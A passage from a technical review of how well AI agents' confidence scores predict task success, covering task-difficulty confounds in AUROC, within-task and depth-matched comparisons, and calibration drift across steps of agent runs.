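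"Between-task" figures differ even more. Bulut's compares individual attempts from different tasks. Zhou and colleagues compute each question's average score and success rate, then measure how often the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average score, leaving out pairs with equal success rates. In the twenty-task example, this measure, called a C-index, is 1.0, while Bulut's between-task AUROC is 0.907. A C-index therefore can't be used in the identity, and part of the gap between it and a within-task AUROC comes from comparing averages, which are less noisy than individual attempts.

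With that qualification, Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with Bulut's. They tested four measures of token-level certainty with five reasoning models on competition math and graduate-level science. For every combination of model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions by success rate than at ranking answers to the same question. The size of this gap varied. GPT-OSS-20B's certainty was close to chance at ranking answers to the same question, while Gemma 4-E4B's was fairly informative for both rankings. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, and the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

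An earlier measure, Within-Question Discrimination, comes from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025). It pairs each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question, and reports the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Every pair counts equally. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues needed this measure because they were using confidence to choose among several answers to one question. They sampled answers, took a vote weighted by confidence, and measured how many fewer samples this required than a plain majority vote.

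| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Within-Question Discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token for "correct" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The figures are averages over nine models and four datasets, with ten weighted votes per question. The method with the best-calibrated confidence was the least useful for choosing an answer, and the within-question measure correctly ranked all four methods by this usefulness. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the twenty-task example, where a perfectly calibrated score is useless for choosing an answer. The gains in accuracy were small, at most 1.1%, which is roughly consistent with Althoubi's finding that weighted votes seldom change the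 answer.

### Pooling can change which method looks best

Pooling can reverse a comparison between methods when the parts of a benchmark differ greatly in difficulty. Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026) warn of this in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, a paper on models that take text, images, audio and video. Accuracy ranges from about 40% to over 80% across the four parts of their benchmark. Most success–failure pairs combine answers from different parts, so a score that is merely higher on the easy parts will rank many of these pairs correctly.

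| Model and score | Pooled AUROC | Average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, spread of sampled answers | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini, match between reasoning and media | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM, model's stated confidence | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM, combined reasoning score | 0.650 | 0.660 |

For both models, the score that does better on the pooled data does slightly worse on the average. The averages are so close that neither method is clearly better, although the pooled advantages of 0.025 and 0.048 would have made one look better.

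Averaging over the parts removes differences between them but leaves differences in difficulty between the questions within each part. Ghinassi and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. They sampled six answers to each question and compared only questions on which the same share of answers agreed. On images with Gemini, the AUROC of the match between reasoning and media dropped from 0.732 to 0.575. Agreement between answers partly reflects how easy a question is, so the drop is some evidence that difficulty contributed to the higher figure, though agreement also carries information beyond difficulty.

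### The same problem in weather forecasting and medicine

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands, one warm and one cold, where no forecast can do better than a random draw from the island's usual temperatures. The forecasts concern whether the temperature will exceed zero. Standard measures, including one based on AUROC, still show skill when the islands are pooled, and more of it as the climates diverge. If the warm island exceeds zero on 84% of days and the cold one on 16%, the pooled AUROC is about 0.84. Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each climate and then averaging. They also note that when the climates are very different, almost any forecast gets a nearly perfect score, so good forecasts are hard to distinguish from mediocre ones.

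Medical statisticians have a standard correction. Prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, is a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and PSA rises with age anyway, so a pooled comparison gives the marker credit for detecting age. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, instead compare each patient with healthy people of the same age. The area under their adjusted curve is

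$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \int \text{AUROC}(x)\,dH_D(x)$$

where x is the covariate, here age, and H_D is its distribution among people with the disease. If failure takes the place of disease and the task takes the place of age, this is the within-task AUROC weighted by failures, the same average that Bulut reports.

Pooling doesn't always flatter a test. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, simulate a test that works equally well at every value of a covariate, although its readings rise with the covariate. Their settings imply an AUROC of 0.72 at any fixed value. The pooled figure depends on who has the disease:

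| Covariate in people with the disease | Pooled AUROC | Adjusted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in healthy people | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Higher | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Lower | 0.38 | 0.72 |

An agent's confidence could match the pattern in the last row if it were higher on hard tasks for an unrelated reason, such as their longer instructions, and a useful score would then look worse than chance. The Llama agent's below-chance result on ALFWorld may be a similar case, with step index as the covariate.

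The pooled curve does measure how well a single cutoff works across all cases. A single PSA cutoff produces far more false alarms among older men. In the twenty-task example, stopping every run that scores below 0.5 would stop all 100 attempts at hard tasks, including the ten that would have succeeded, and miss all ten failures on easy tasks.

Janes and Pepe distinguish the adjusted AUROC from a test's added value over the covariate. A score could rank attempts at the same task well and still add little to a difficulty baseline if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on most tasks. Comparing the baseline with and without the score would then understate how much the score helps someone choose between two attempts at one of the few tasks with mixed outcomes.

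## Can agents tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task?

Agents can barely tell a good attempt from a bad one early in a run. For the same agent and task, most scores from the first few steps are little better than chance at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. The ranking improves as the run goes on, and more for weak agents than for strong ones. Some of the early weakness may be unavoidable, because no score can predict an outcome that is still undecided.

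### Fixing the task, then the step

For each mixed-outcome task s, Hathidara takes all the confidences from successful attempts, the set Pₛ, and all those from failed attempts, Nₛ, and computes

$$A_s = \frac{1}{|P_s|\,|N_s|}\sum_{a \in P_s}\sum_{b \in N_s} h(a,b)$$

where h is 1 if a is higher than b, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. Within-task AUROC is the average of Aₛ over the mixed-outcome tasks.

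Comparing attempts at the same task removes task difficulty as a confound, but if every step has a score, the step's position in the run is still a confound. For example, if a successful attempt takes 3 steps and a failed attempt at the same task takes 6, scoring each step by its number gives a within-task AUROC of 0.75.

Depth-matched AUROC also holds the step index fixed. It calculates a separate A for each combination of task and step at which both a successful and a failed attempt have a score, then averages over those combinations. In the example, the two attempts tie at each of the first three steps, so the result is 0.5. The calculation excludes the failed attempt's last three steps because the successful attempt has no matching steps.

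The set of attempts being compared can therefore change during the run. By step 30, the quick successes have finished, and only slow successes remain to compare with failures. This change alone could raise depth-matched AUROC between steps 5 and 30. Also, a task with one 30-step success counts up to six times as much as a task whose only success took 5 steps.

Both measures need repeated attempts, and many tasks yield no usable pairs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives the chance of at least one success and one failure in r attempts as 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ, where q is the agent's success rate on the task. For a task with a 10% success rate, this chance is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten.

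### Two cheaper controls

Researchers without enough repeated attempts at each task can subtract the trend with length from the score (residualizing) or compare runs on tasks of similar difficulty, but neither method fully replaces comparing attempts at the same task.

| Method | Removes | Can leave in | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task AUROC | Differences between tasks | Position in the run | Repeated attempts with both outcomes |
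| Depth-matched AUROC | Differences between tasks, and position | Changes in which runs are still going | The same, with scores at matching steps |
| Residualizing on length | The fitted trend with length | Difficulty that length doesn't reflect | One attempt per task |
| Difficulty bands | Differences between bands | Differences between tasks in a band | A difficulty estimate for every task |

Hathidara had to residualize in one set of experiments, which used a single recorded run per game. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence c at each recorded step, with a reward that included 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is the outcome of the run. The games came from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, another text-game environment. These are the pooled AUROCs on held-out recordings:

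| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Trained confidence | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step index and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, length trend removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, length trend removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

On two of the three environments, step index and output length ranked better than the trained confidence. The last row shows that the model also learned something in training that a linear trend in these two features doesn't capture. This could be task difficulty, because each game was run only once, so there are no two attempts at the same game to compare. The WebShop result rests on only about 20 successes.

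Before training, the model's average token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.707 on ALFWorld and 0.810 on WebShop after residualizing, far above its verbalized confidence.

Tasks within a difficulty band can also still differ considerably in difficulty. Suppose a "hard" band contains tasks that an agent solved at most twice in eight runs, and half of the tasks have no successes and half have two. The second half accounts for every success and 6 of every 14 failures. A score based only on each task's success rate then has an AUROC of (8 + 3)/14, or 0.79, inside the band, counting ties as half.

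### What remains of predictors trained on agent runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* applies the within-task test to a much larger set of about 164,000 runs from four public collections. It compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and weights each model–task combination by its number of success–failure pairs. At most 0.07% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROCs came from the same model and task.

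The team compared several kinds of predictor. Some never saw the current run. One of these, the difficulty oracle, scored each run by the same model's failure rate on that task. Others used the turn counts, message lengths, error messages, repetition, variety of tools and words in the first few turns. The team trained these with logistic regression and gradient boosting, and never put the same task in both the training and test data. It also tested published monitors and probes of the model's activations.

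| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama-3 models | Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Same | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Same | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Same | First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Same | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | Features of the run | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

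The 0.945 is what a predictor could achieve if it used almost perfect knowledge of task difficulty, which a practitioner wouldn't have for a new task. A predictor that used only the bug report's text and the repository's identity had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the Llama runs and 0.616 on the Qwen runs. The run predictors did somewhat better on the pooled data, but for Qwen almost none of the advantage came from telling good attempts at a task from bad ones. The opening turns of a run may just reveal more about the task's difficulty than the bug report does.

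On LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains, a label for the task's difficulty tier and domain had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, higher than any of the run predictors. The outcomes of the model's other attempts at the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for the complete current run. Adding the current run to those outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103, so it improved the ranking but not the accuracy of the probabilities.

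Published monitors did no better early in a run. The team rebuilt the automaton of Cho and colleagues, which represents each run as a path through a finite set of states, and matched its published result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799). After one turn, the rebuilt automaton had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting failures early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen runs before the agent had done anything. Its scores at that point can depend only on the task, so its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5. After five steps, the within-task AUROC of its variants ranged from 0.45 to 0.52.

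The rebuilt automaton also shows how a run's final length can leak into an early forecast. AUROC was 0.630 when the team scored each run a quarter of the way through, but 0.566 when they scored runs at a fixed turn where the predictor saw about as much of the run. Finding the quarter point requires knowing the run's final length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

For the probes, the team replayed coding runs by two open models and read the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, although the activations identified the repository almost perfectly and predicted length with an R² of up to 0.98. A baseline with three length features beat the best 2,048-dimensional probe on pooled AUROC at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093, but the baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50. For the first model, the data rule out a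 within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal of 0.53.

The Llama runs are the main exception to the near-chance results. Some of the rise in AUROC from 0.517 to 0.653 could have come from short runs dropping out, since fewer than half reached turn 20. But AUROC also rose from 0.509 to 0.598 between turns 1 and 10 in a comparison that used the same 63,657 runs at both turns. So information about the attempt does build up as the run proceeds.

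Within-task AUROC also seems to be lower for stronger models. At turn 10, it was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and 0.569 for the largest, with 405 billion. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, its correlation with capability was −0.66, and it ranged from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual values are noisy because a model had about 29 mixed-outcome tasks on average, with two pairs each, so chance alone would typically shift its AUROC by about 0.08. The trend across all 17 is more convincing, although the models differ in more than capability. One possible explanation is that weak agents fail in visible ways, such as repeated error messages, while strong agents fix those errors and fail because of a plausible but wrong patch.

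A within-task AUROC of 0.55 is of little use for deciding which runs to stop early. In replays of recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget, adding early stopping to good task selection helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget, or about 0.93 with a smaller one.

### An agent's own confidence, before and after training

The predictors above learned from other runs. Hathidara instead asked the acting agent, at every step, to estimate its chance of success. The live ALFWorld experiments used 128 tasks with several attempts each, so attempts could be compared at the same step. The depth-only baseline gives step t a score of −t.

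| Comparison, untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Stated confidence | Step index alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 |

In the first two rows, the agent's confidence ranks attempts worse than a step counter does, even with the task held fixed. Failed attempts last longer on ALFWorld, so their late steps give the counter an advantage. The third row removes that advantage, and confidence still ranks attempts better than chance, with a 95% interval from 0.565 to 0.715. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model had a similar score of 0.616. This is fairly good evidence that an untrained agent's confidence contains some information about how the attempt is going.

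The evidence is weaker for the first three steps, where the within-task AUROC was 0.606 for the smaller model, with an interval that barely excluded 0.5, and 0.456 for the larger one. So most of the 0.689 in the last row must come from ranking tasks against each other.

Hathidara then trained the smaller agent on its own runs. In each round, the agent made a group of six attempts at each of four tasks, and group-relative policy optimization raised the probability of outputs with above-average reward for their group. The reward depended on whether the attempt succeeded and on how close the stated confidence was to that outcome. Four versions of the reward improved the pooled AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101 over the first three steps. A control that rewarded only the correct output format improved it by 0.019, and the interval for that gain included zero.

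Training mostly taught the agent to recognize hard tasks sooner. The pooled AUROC of the first confidence, which the agent stated before the game had responded to any action, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The within-task AUROC at that step remained statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over the first three steps, the estimated within-task changes were all slightly negative, but none was statistically significant. The depth-matched changes ranged from −0.026 to +0.052, and their intervals also included zero.

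The training method helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, training rewards low confidence at every step of all six, so the agent learns that such tasks are hard. It can learn what separates a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had mixed outcomes for each version of the agent, and the comparison before and after training could use only the 7 to 13 tasks that were mixed both times. For one reward with 12 such tasks, the interval was −0.184 to +0.059.

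In TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, and both intervals excluded zero. There was no gain over whole runs. Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.476 before training and 0.506 after it, so the trained agent was still at chance. The format-only control had 0.517. Training also changed how often the agent stated a confidence, and Hathidara could not separate this from the effect of the calibration reward. I would not read much foresight into these gains, and a replication with more mixed-outcome tasks would be better evidence than these intervals.

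### Confidence after the agent stops changing direction

The best results come from scores taken at the end of the run. *Last Step Matters* studies five open models that search the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks, with up to 80 tool calls and eight runs per question. Confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, while no uncertainty score tested had a mean above 0.60 halfway through the run. The 0.85 is pooled over questions, and the study did not compare final-step confidence with step count.

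The 0.85 probably combines task difficulty with information about the attempt. For GLM-4.7 on the BrowseComp benchmark, final-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.915. Entropy over the eight answers to each question had an AUROC of 0.844, even though it gives all eight runs the same score. Eight runs per question would have been enough to calculate a within-task AUROC, but the study does not report one.

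Agents often abandon one line of search for another. The team detected these changes from phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs. They then grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into difficulty bands by how many of the eight runs succeeded, and measured confidence around the last change of direction.

| Successes in eight runs | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last change | AUROC five steps after it |
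|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 (hard) | 4.8% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 (medium) | 50.3% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 (easy) | 90.9% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The medium band is the most informative. Its questions have success rates between 3/8 and 5/8, so a score based only on those rates would have an AUROC of at most 0.63, well below the measured 0.821. The hard band is much weaker evidence. Only 4.8% of its runs succeeded, so at least three fifths of its questions must have had no successes, and a score based only on success rates would have an AUROC of 0.82 or more. These limits are approximate because the table's AUROCs leave out runs that never changed direction. The bands also don't control for length.

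So the medium band is good evidence that confidence can reflect the current attempt once the agent has settled on a line of search. This would be hard to use in live monitoring, because nobody can know during the run whether the agent will change direction again.

The weak results earlier in the run may also be partly due to the question, since agents in the main experiment rated how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. When the team asked one of the models, in two different ways, whether its current path would lead to the right answer, they found the same late rise.

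Confidence earlier in the run was more informative on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Halfway through the run, its AUROC was between 0.655 and 0.781 for three models. Agents changed direction about twice per run on TerminalBench, compared with 8.5 times on BrowseComp. *Last Step Matters* suggests that the outcome depends more on what the agent has already done when commands have lasting effects, such as edits to files. But the figures are pooled over 89 tasks, so they might also mean that difficulty is easier to recognize in command-line work.

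Halfway through BrowseComp runs, a second model watching for repeated failed searches predicted the outcome better than the agent's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.680 against 0.560. Hard questions cause failed searches in every attempt, so this comparison also needs to be made between attempts at the same task before it counts as evidence about the run.

### Agreement between runs can survive a difficulty control

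A score can remain predictive after adjusting for difficulty but still fail to rank two attempts at the same task. In Mehta's study of repeated runs, for example, success rates were 18 to 45 percentage points higher on questions where an agent followed at most two different action sequences in ten runs than on questions where it followed four or more.

Mehta measured a question's difficulty by the average success of all four models and sorted the questions into three bands. The gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank but mostly remained:

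| Band | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132 questions) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

The negative gaps on hard questions came partly from strict grading, which rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule, all four gaps were positive. Controlling for difficulty as a continuous variable left a significant correlation for three models. It was strong for Gemini (−0.49) and weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each). Claude's correlation was 0.01, perhaps because it answered most questions correctly and consistently.

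These scores give all ten runs on a question the same value, so their within-task AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the correlations. The correlation that remains after the adjustment may reflect difficulty for one particular model. If a question is hard for Gemini and easy for the other three, its average success looks high, but Gemini's own runs may still differ from one another. Length can also contribute, because longer runs have more chances to diverge. The correlation between average steps and the number of different action sequences was 0.50 to 0.74.

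Agreement can separate attempts at the same task if each run gets its own score, for instance by whether its answer matches the majority. Majority voting uses this information, but with three runs it raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta attributes the small gain to agents often repeating the same mistake, in which case the majority is wrong too.

### How much could any score foresee?

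Before an agent samples its first action, every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. No score can rank the attempts better than chance at that point, so the highest possible within-task AUROC is 0.5. This maximum rises only as the attempts' chances of success diverge.

Suppose that at step 10, half of the attempts at a task have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A perfect score would equal each attempt's true chance of success. If we pick a successful and a failed attempt at random, the probability that the success comes from the better half and the failure from the worse half is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The probability that both come from the same half is 0.48. Their scores are then tied, and AUROC gives ties half credit, so the best possible AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24, or 0.60. If the chances were 90% and 10%, it would be 0.90. A measured AUROC of 0.55 is therefore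 close to the maximum in the first case and far below it in the second.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates such a ceiling on AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical cases. It takes ten runs on each of 20 mixed-outcome cases and has the agent repeat only its final diagnosis ten times per run. The share of correct diagnoses is the oracle's score for that run. Most runs nearly always led to the same result. For weaker agents, however, a substantial minority of runs had a roughly 50% chance of a correct diagnosis even after the agent had gathered all its evidence, so no score based on the run up to that point could have predicted those outcomes.

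Coding agents allow the same measurement at earlier steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in failed runs, restarted the agent from there and counted how often it now succeeded. They call this probability the prefix value:

$$V(h_t) = P(Y = 1 \mid h_t,\ \text{budget } B - t)$$

Here hₜ is the history up to step t and B is the step budget. The value starts at the task's pass rate and ends at zero for a failed run. Their main agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, made eight attempts at each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. It succeeded between two and six times on only 21. The team measured 47 failed runs from those 21 tasks, using an average of 331 restarts per run.

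The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. A median of six steps after the drop, the run passed a point beyond which the team was confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. For a second, weaker agent, the largest drop came at 27%. So at least on these tasks, failing attempts had often become much less promising well before they ended, which leaves room for better uncertainty scores than those tested so far.

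It is less clear how much could be known in the first few steps. For 30 failing runs, the team found a point where starting again looked better than continuing, at step 7 on average. Fresh attempts with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, while continuing would have succeeded 26%. The team chose these points because the difference looked large there, so the typical difference at step 7 is probably smaller.

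Shen and colleagues measured only failed runs, so their data don't give a within-task ceiling, which would require the same curves for successful attempts. The chance of success also falls partly because later restarts have fewer steps left. When they repeated ten of the curves with the full budget, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original place in six curves and moved later in the other four. In 30 of the 47 runs, the loss was spread over several steps, which makes any single "decisive" step uncertain.

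The early drops are also hard to see in a transcript. The step with the largest drop was usually an ordinary action, such as reading a file, after which the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Four language-model judges read the complete runs and marked the first mistake, but the chance of success had not fallen at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the team tested. Counts of errors and repeated actions would probably miss these drops too, which may be why the predictors for the Qwen3-Coder runs still did no better than random guessing after 20 turns.

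Complete runs contain clearer evidence of whether an attempt succeeded. A human annotator who did not know the outcomes marked a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs and in 1 of 10 successful ones. Used as a yes-or-no score, these marks give an AUROC of 0.83. The runs came from tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so differences in task difficulty could contribute less to this result, though ten successful runs are too few for a precise estimate. Two of the newer judges marked a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs but also in 8 of 10 successful ones, for an AUROC of only 0.59.

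## Is a score that is calibrated overall also calibrated at each stage of a run?

A score that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated at each stage of a run, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.6 chance of success at each of 200 checkpoints, 100 early in their runs and 100 late. Successful runs account for 80 of the early checkpoints and 40 of the late ones. That is 120 of 200, or 60%, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the agent is too pessimistic early and too optimistic late, so someone who trusts its late forecasts will expect 40% of those runs to fail when 60% do.

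The signed gap, which is a group's mean forecast minus its success rate, shows this. The gap is −0.2 for the early checkpoints and +0.2 for the late ones. A positive gap means the agent is overconfident.

### Measuring calibration by stage

Lin and colleagues call the pooled measure trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It is ordinary ECE, computed by comparing each checkpoint's forecast with the final outcome of its run.

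To measure calibration by stage, sort the checkpoints into groups, such as one group per step index, and apply the same formula inside each group g. This gives a value ECE_g for every group, which the team summarizes by the average and the worst:

$$\overline{\text{ECE}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{ECE}_g, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\max} = \max_{g \in G} \text{ECE}_g, \qquad \text{gap}_g = \bar{c}_g - \bar{y}_g$$

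Here |G| is the number of groups, and c̄_g and ȳ_g are the mean forecast and success rate in group g. In the opening example, TC-ECE is 0, but the average and the worst value are both 0.2.

The worst-group value is never lower than the pooled TC-ECE, but the average across groups can be, because it gives every group the same weight. If one group has 90 checkpoints with a gap of +0.2, another has 10 with no gap, and all the forecasts share a bin, TC-ECE is 0.18 and the average is 0.10. TC-ECE also gives long runs more weight, since a 50-step run has ten times as many checkpoints as a 5-step run. For the Qwen agent on HotpotQA, it was 0.125 with checkpoints weighted equally and 0.147 with runs weighted equally.

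### Small groups look miscalibrated by chance

Suppose a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. The observed success rate will still miss 0.5 by about 0.04 on average in a group of 100 runs, and by about 0.19 in a group of four. The worst-group value is the largest of these errors, which often comes from one of the smallest groups. Sorting each group into confidence bins makes the problem worse because each bin holds fewer runs.

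For the Qwen agent's stated chance of success on HotpotQA, the worst step had an ECE of 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled value. To test whether this ratio is unusual, Lin and colleagues simulated a predictor that was calibrated at every step, using the real checkpoint counts, groups and bins. Across 20,000 draws, the median ratio of worst-group to pooled error was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios fell between 1.13 and 5.02. A ratio of 2.3 is therefore about what a calibrated predictor would produce by chance. Of the five predictors the team tested, only the recalibrated confidence exceeded the range, with a ratio of 9.3.

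An ordinary ratio doesn't mean that the forecasts were calibrated at each step. The ratio doesn't show the direction of the errors, and the calculation left out steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints, including steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting a signed gap for every step, along with the number of checkpoints, because a signed gap compares two averages without bins and so needs much less data. It can still miss errors, because overconfident and underconfident forecasts at the same step can cancel.

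### The drift toward overconfidence

These are the Qwen agent's signed gaps on HotpotQA:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean stated chance | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
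| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The signed gap averages only about +0.01 over all 954 checkpoints, but the agent starts clearly underconfident and ends very overconfident. Although the late groups are small, the gap increased from early to late steps in all 5,000 bootstrap resamples of whole runs.

The last row shows the results after the team fitted a single increasing function from stated confidence to probability, using all checkpoints together. This recalibration lowered TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks like near-perfect calibration. It shrank the large gaps at steps 1 and 3, but the average gap over steps 4 to 6 rose from +0.29 to +0.30.

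The function couldn't fix the late steps because its only input was the stated confidence. On average, the agent stated 0.49 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 6, but the success rates were 0.66 and 0.13. The function had to treat these forecasts almost alike, and since 90% of the checkpoints came from the first three steps, it mostly fitted those. Adding step index as an input, or fitting a separate function for late steps, would address this directly. However, the 99 late checkpoints came from only 55 runs, so a late-step function would have little data.

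The gap also grew in the other three configurations. In the table, "early" means steps 1 to 10 on ALFWorld and "late" means steps 41 to 50.

| Agent and task | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Both Qwen agents began underconfident, while Gemini and Llama were overconfident from the start. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had about twice the pooled calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). The estimate of Gemini's late gap uses only 13 checkpoints and has a 95% interval from 0.333 to 0.843, so the gap's direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

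The ALFWorld agents' confidence in their current action was instead too low throughout the run, by 0.311 over the last ten steps for Qwen and 0.133 for Llama. Late in a run, the same agent therefore underestimated the chance that its current action was correct and overestimated its chance of finishing the task. The scoring of actions may explain part of this, because any action that didn't take the agent further from the goal counted as correct, even a wasted one. But the result still means that checking the calibration of one kind of confidence tells you little about the other.

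### Easy runs finish first

A forecast that stays the same throughout a run can become overconfident at later steps if easier tasks finish sooner. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Fifty are on easy tasks, end after step 3 and succeed 90% of the time. The other 50 are on hard tasks, continue to step 10 and succeed 30% of the time. A constant forecast of 0.6 is calibrated for the first three steps, when all the runs are still going. From step 4 on, only the hard runs remain, and the same forecast is too high by 0.3.

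This selection effect is large on HotpotQA. A constant forecast of 0.657, the overall success rate, would have had a gap of zero at step 1 and +0.52 at step 6, slightly more drift than the agent's own forecasts showed. The agent's mean confidence rose sharply over the first three steps while the success rate barely moved, so the early drift came from the agent's forecasts. After step 3, its mean confidence fell, but the success rate among the remaining runs fell faster. Selection may also explain part of the fall in confidence, if the most confident runs were the ones that finished.

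On ALFWorld, if nearly all the runs that end early are successes, the success rate among the remaining runs falls, but by no more than its overall value. For Llama, that limits the drop to 0.317, yet the gap between its stated confidence and its success rate grew by 0.530. Its stated confidence must therefore have risen by at least 0.21 as its remaining runs became less likely to succeed. For Qwen, the success rate could have dropped by up to 0.514 and the gap grew by 0.536, so this selection effect could account for nearly all of the growth.

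Overconfidence caused by selection still matters to someone watching the run. At step 4, they know that the run hasn't finished, and a calibrated forecast would take that into account. But the drift alone doesn't show that the agent becomes more confident as it fails.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models reasoning step by step toward a single answer, with calibration error rising over eight step positions while mean confidence stayed nearly constant. The evidence is weak, though. The paper calls the rise monotone, which would give a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation it reports is 0.27 (p = 0.45).

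Selection also affects how to interpret improvements in pooled calibration. Hathidara's training lowered the ALFWorld agent's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. But only about 6% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 6% would have given those steps an ECE near zero. Signed gaps at each step would show whether the training also corrected the late forecasts.

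### Step index or share of final length?

Researchers often group checkpoints by the share of the run completed, t/T, where t is the step index and T is the total number of steps. This grouping can change whether a score looks overconfident or underconfident. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found underconfidence at step 1 but overconfidence in the first quarter of the run.

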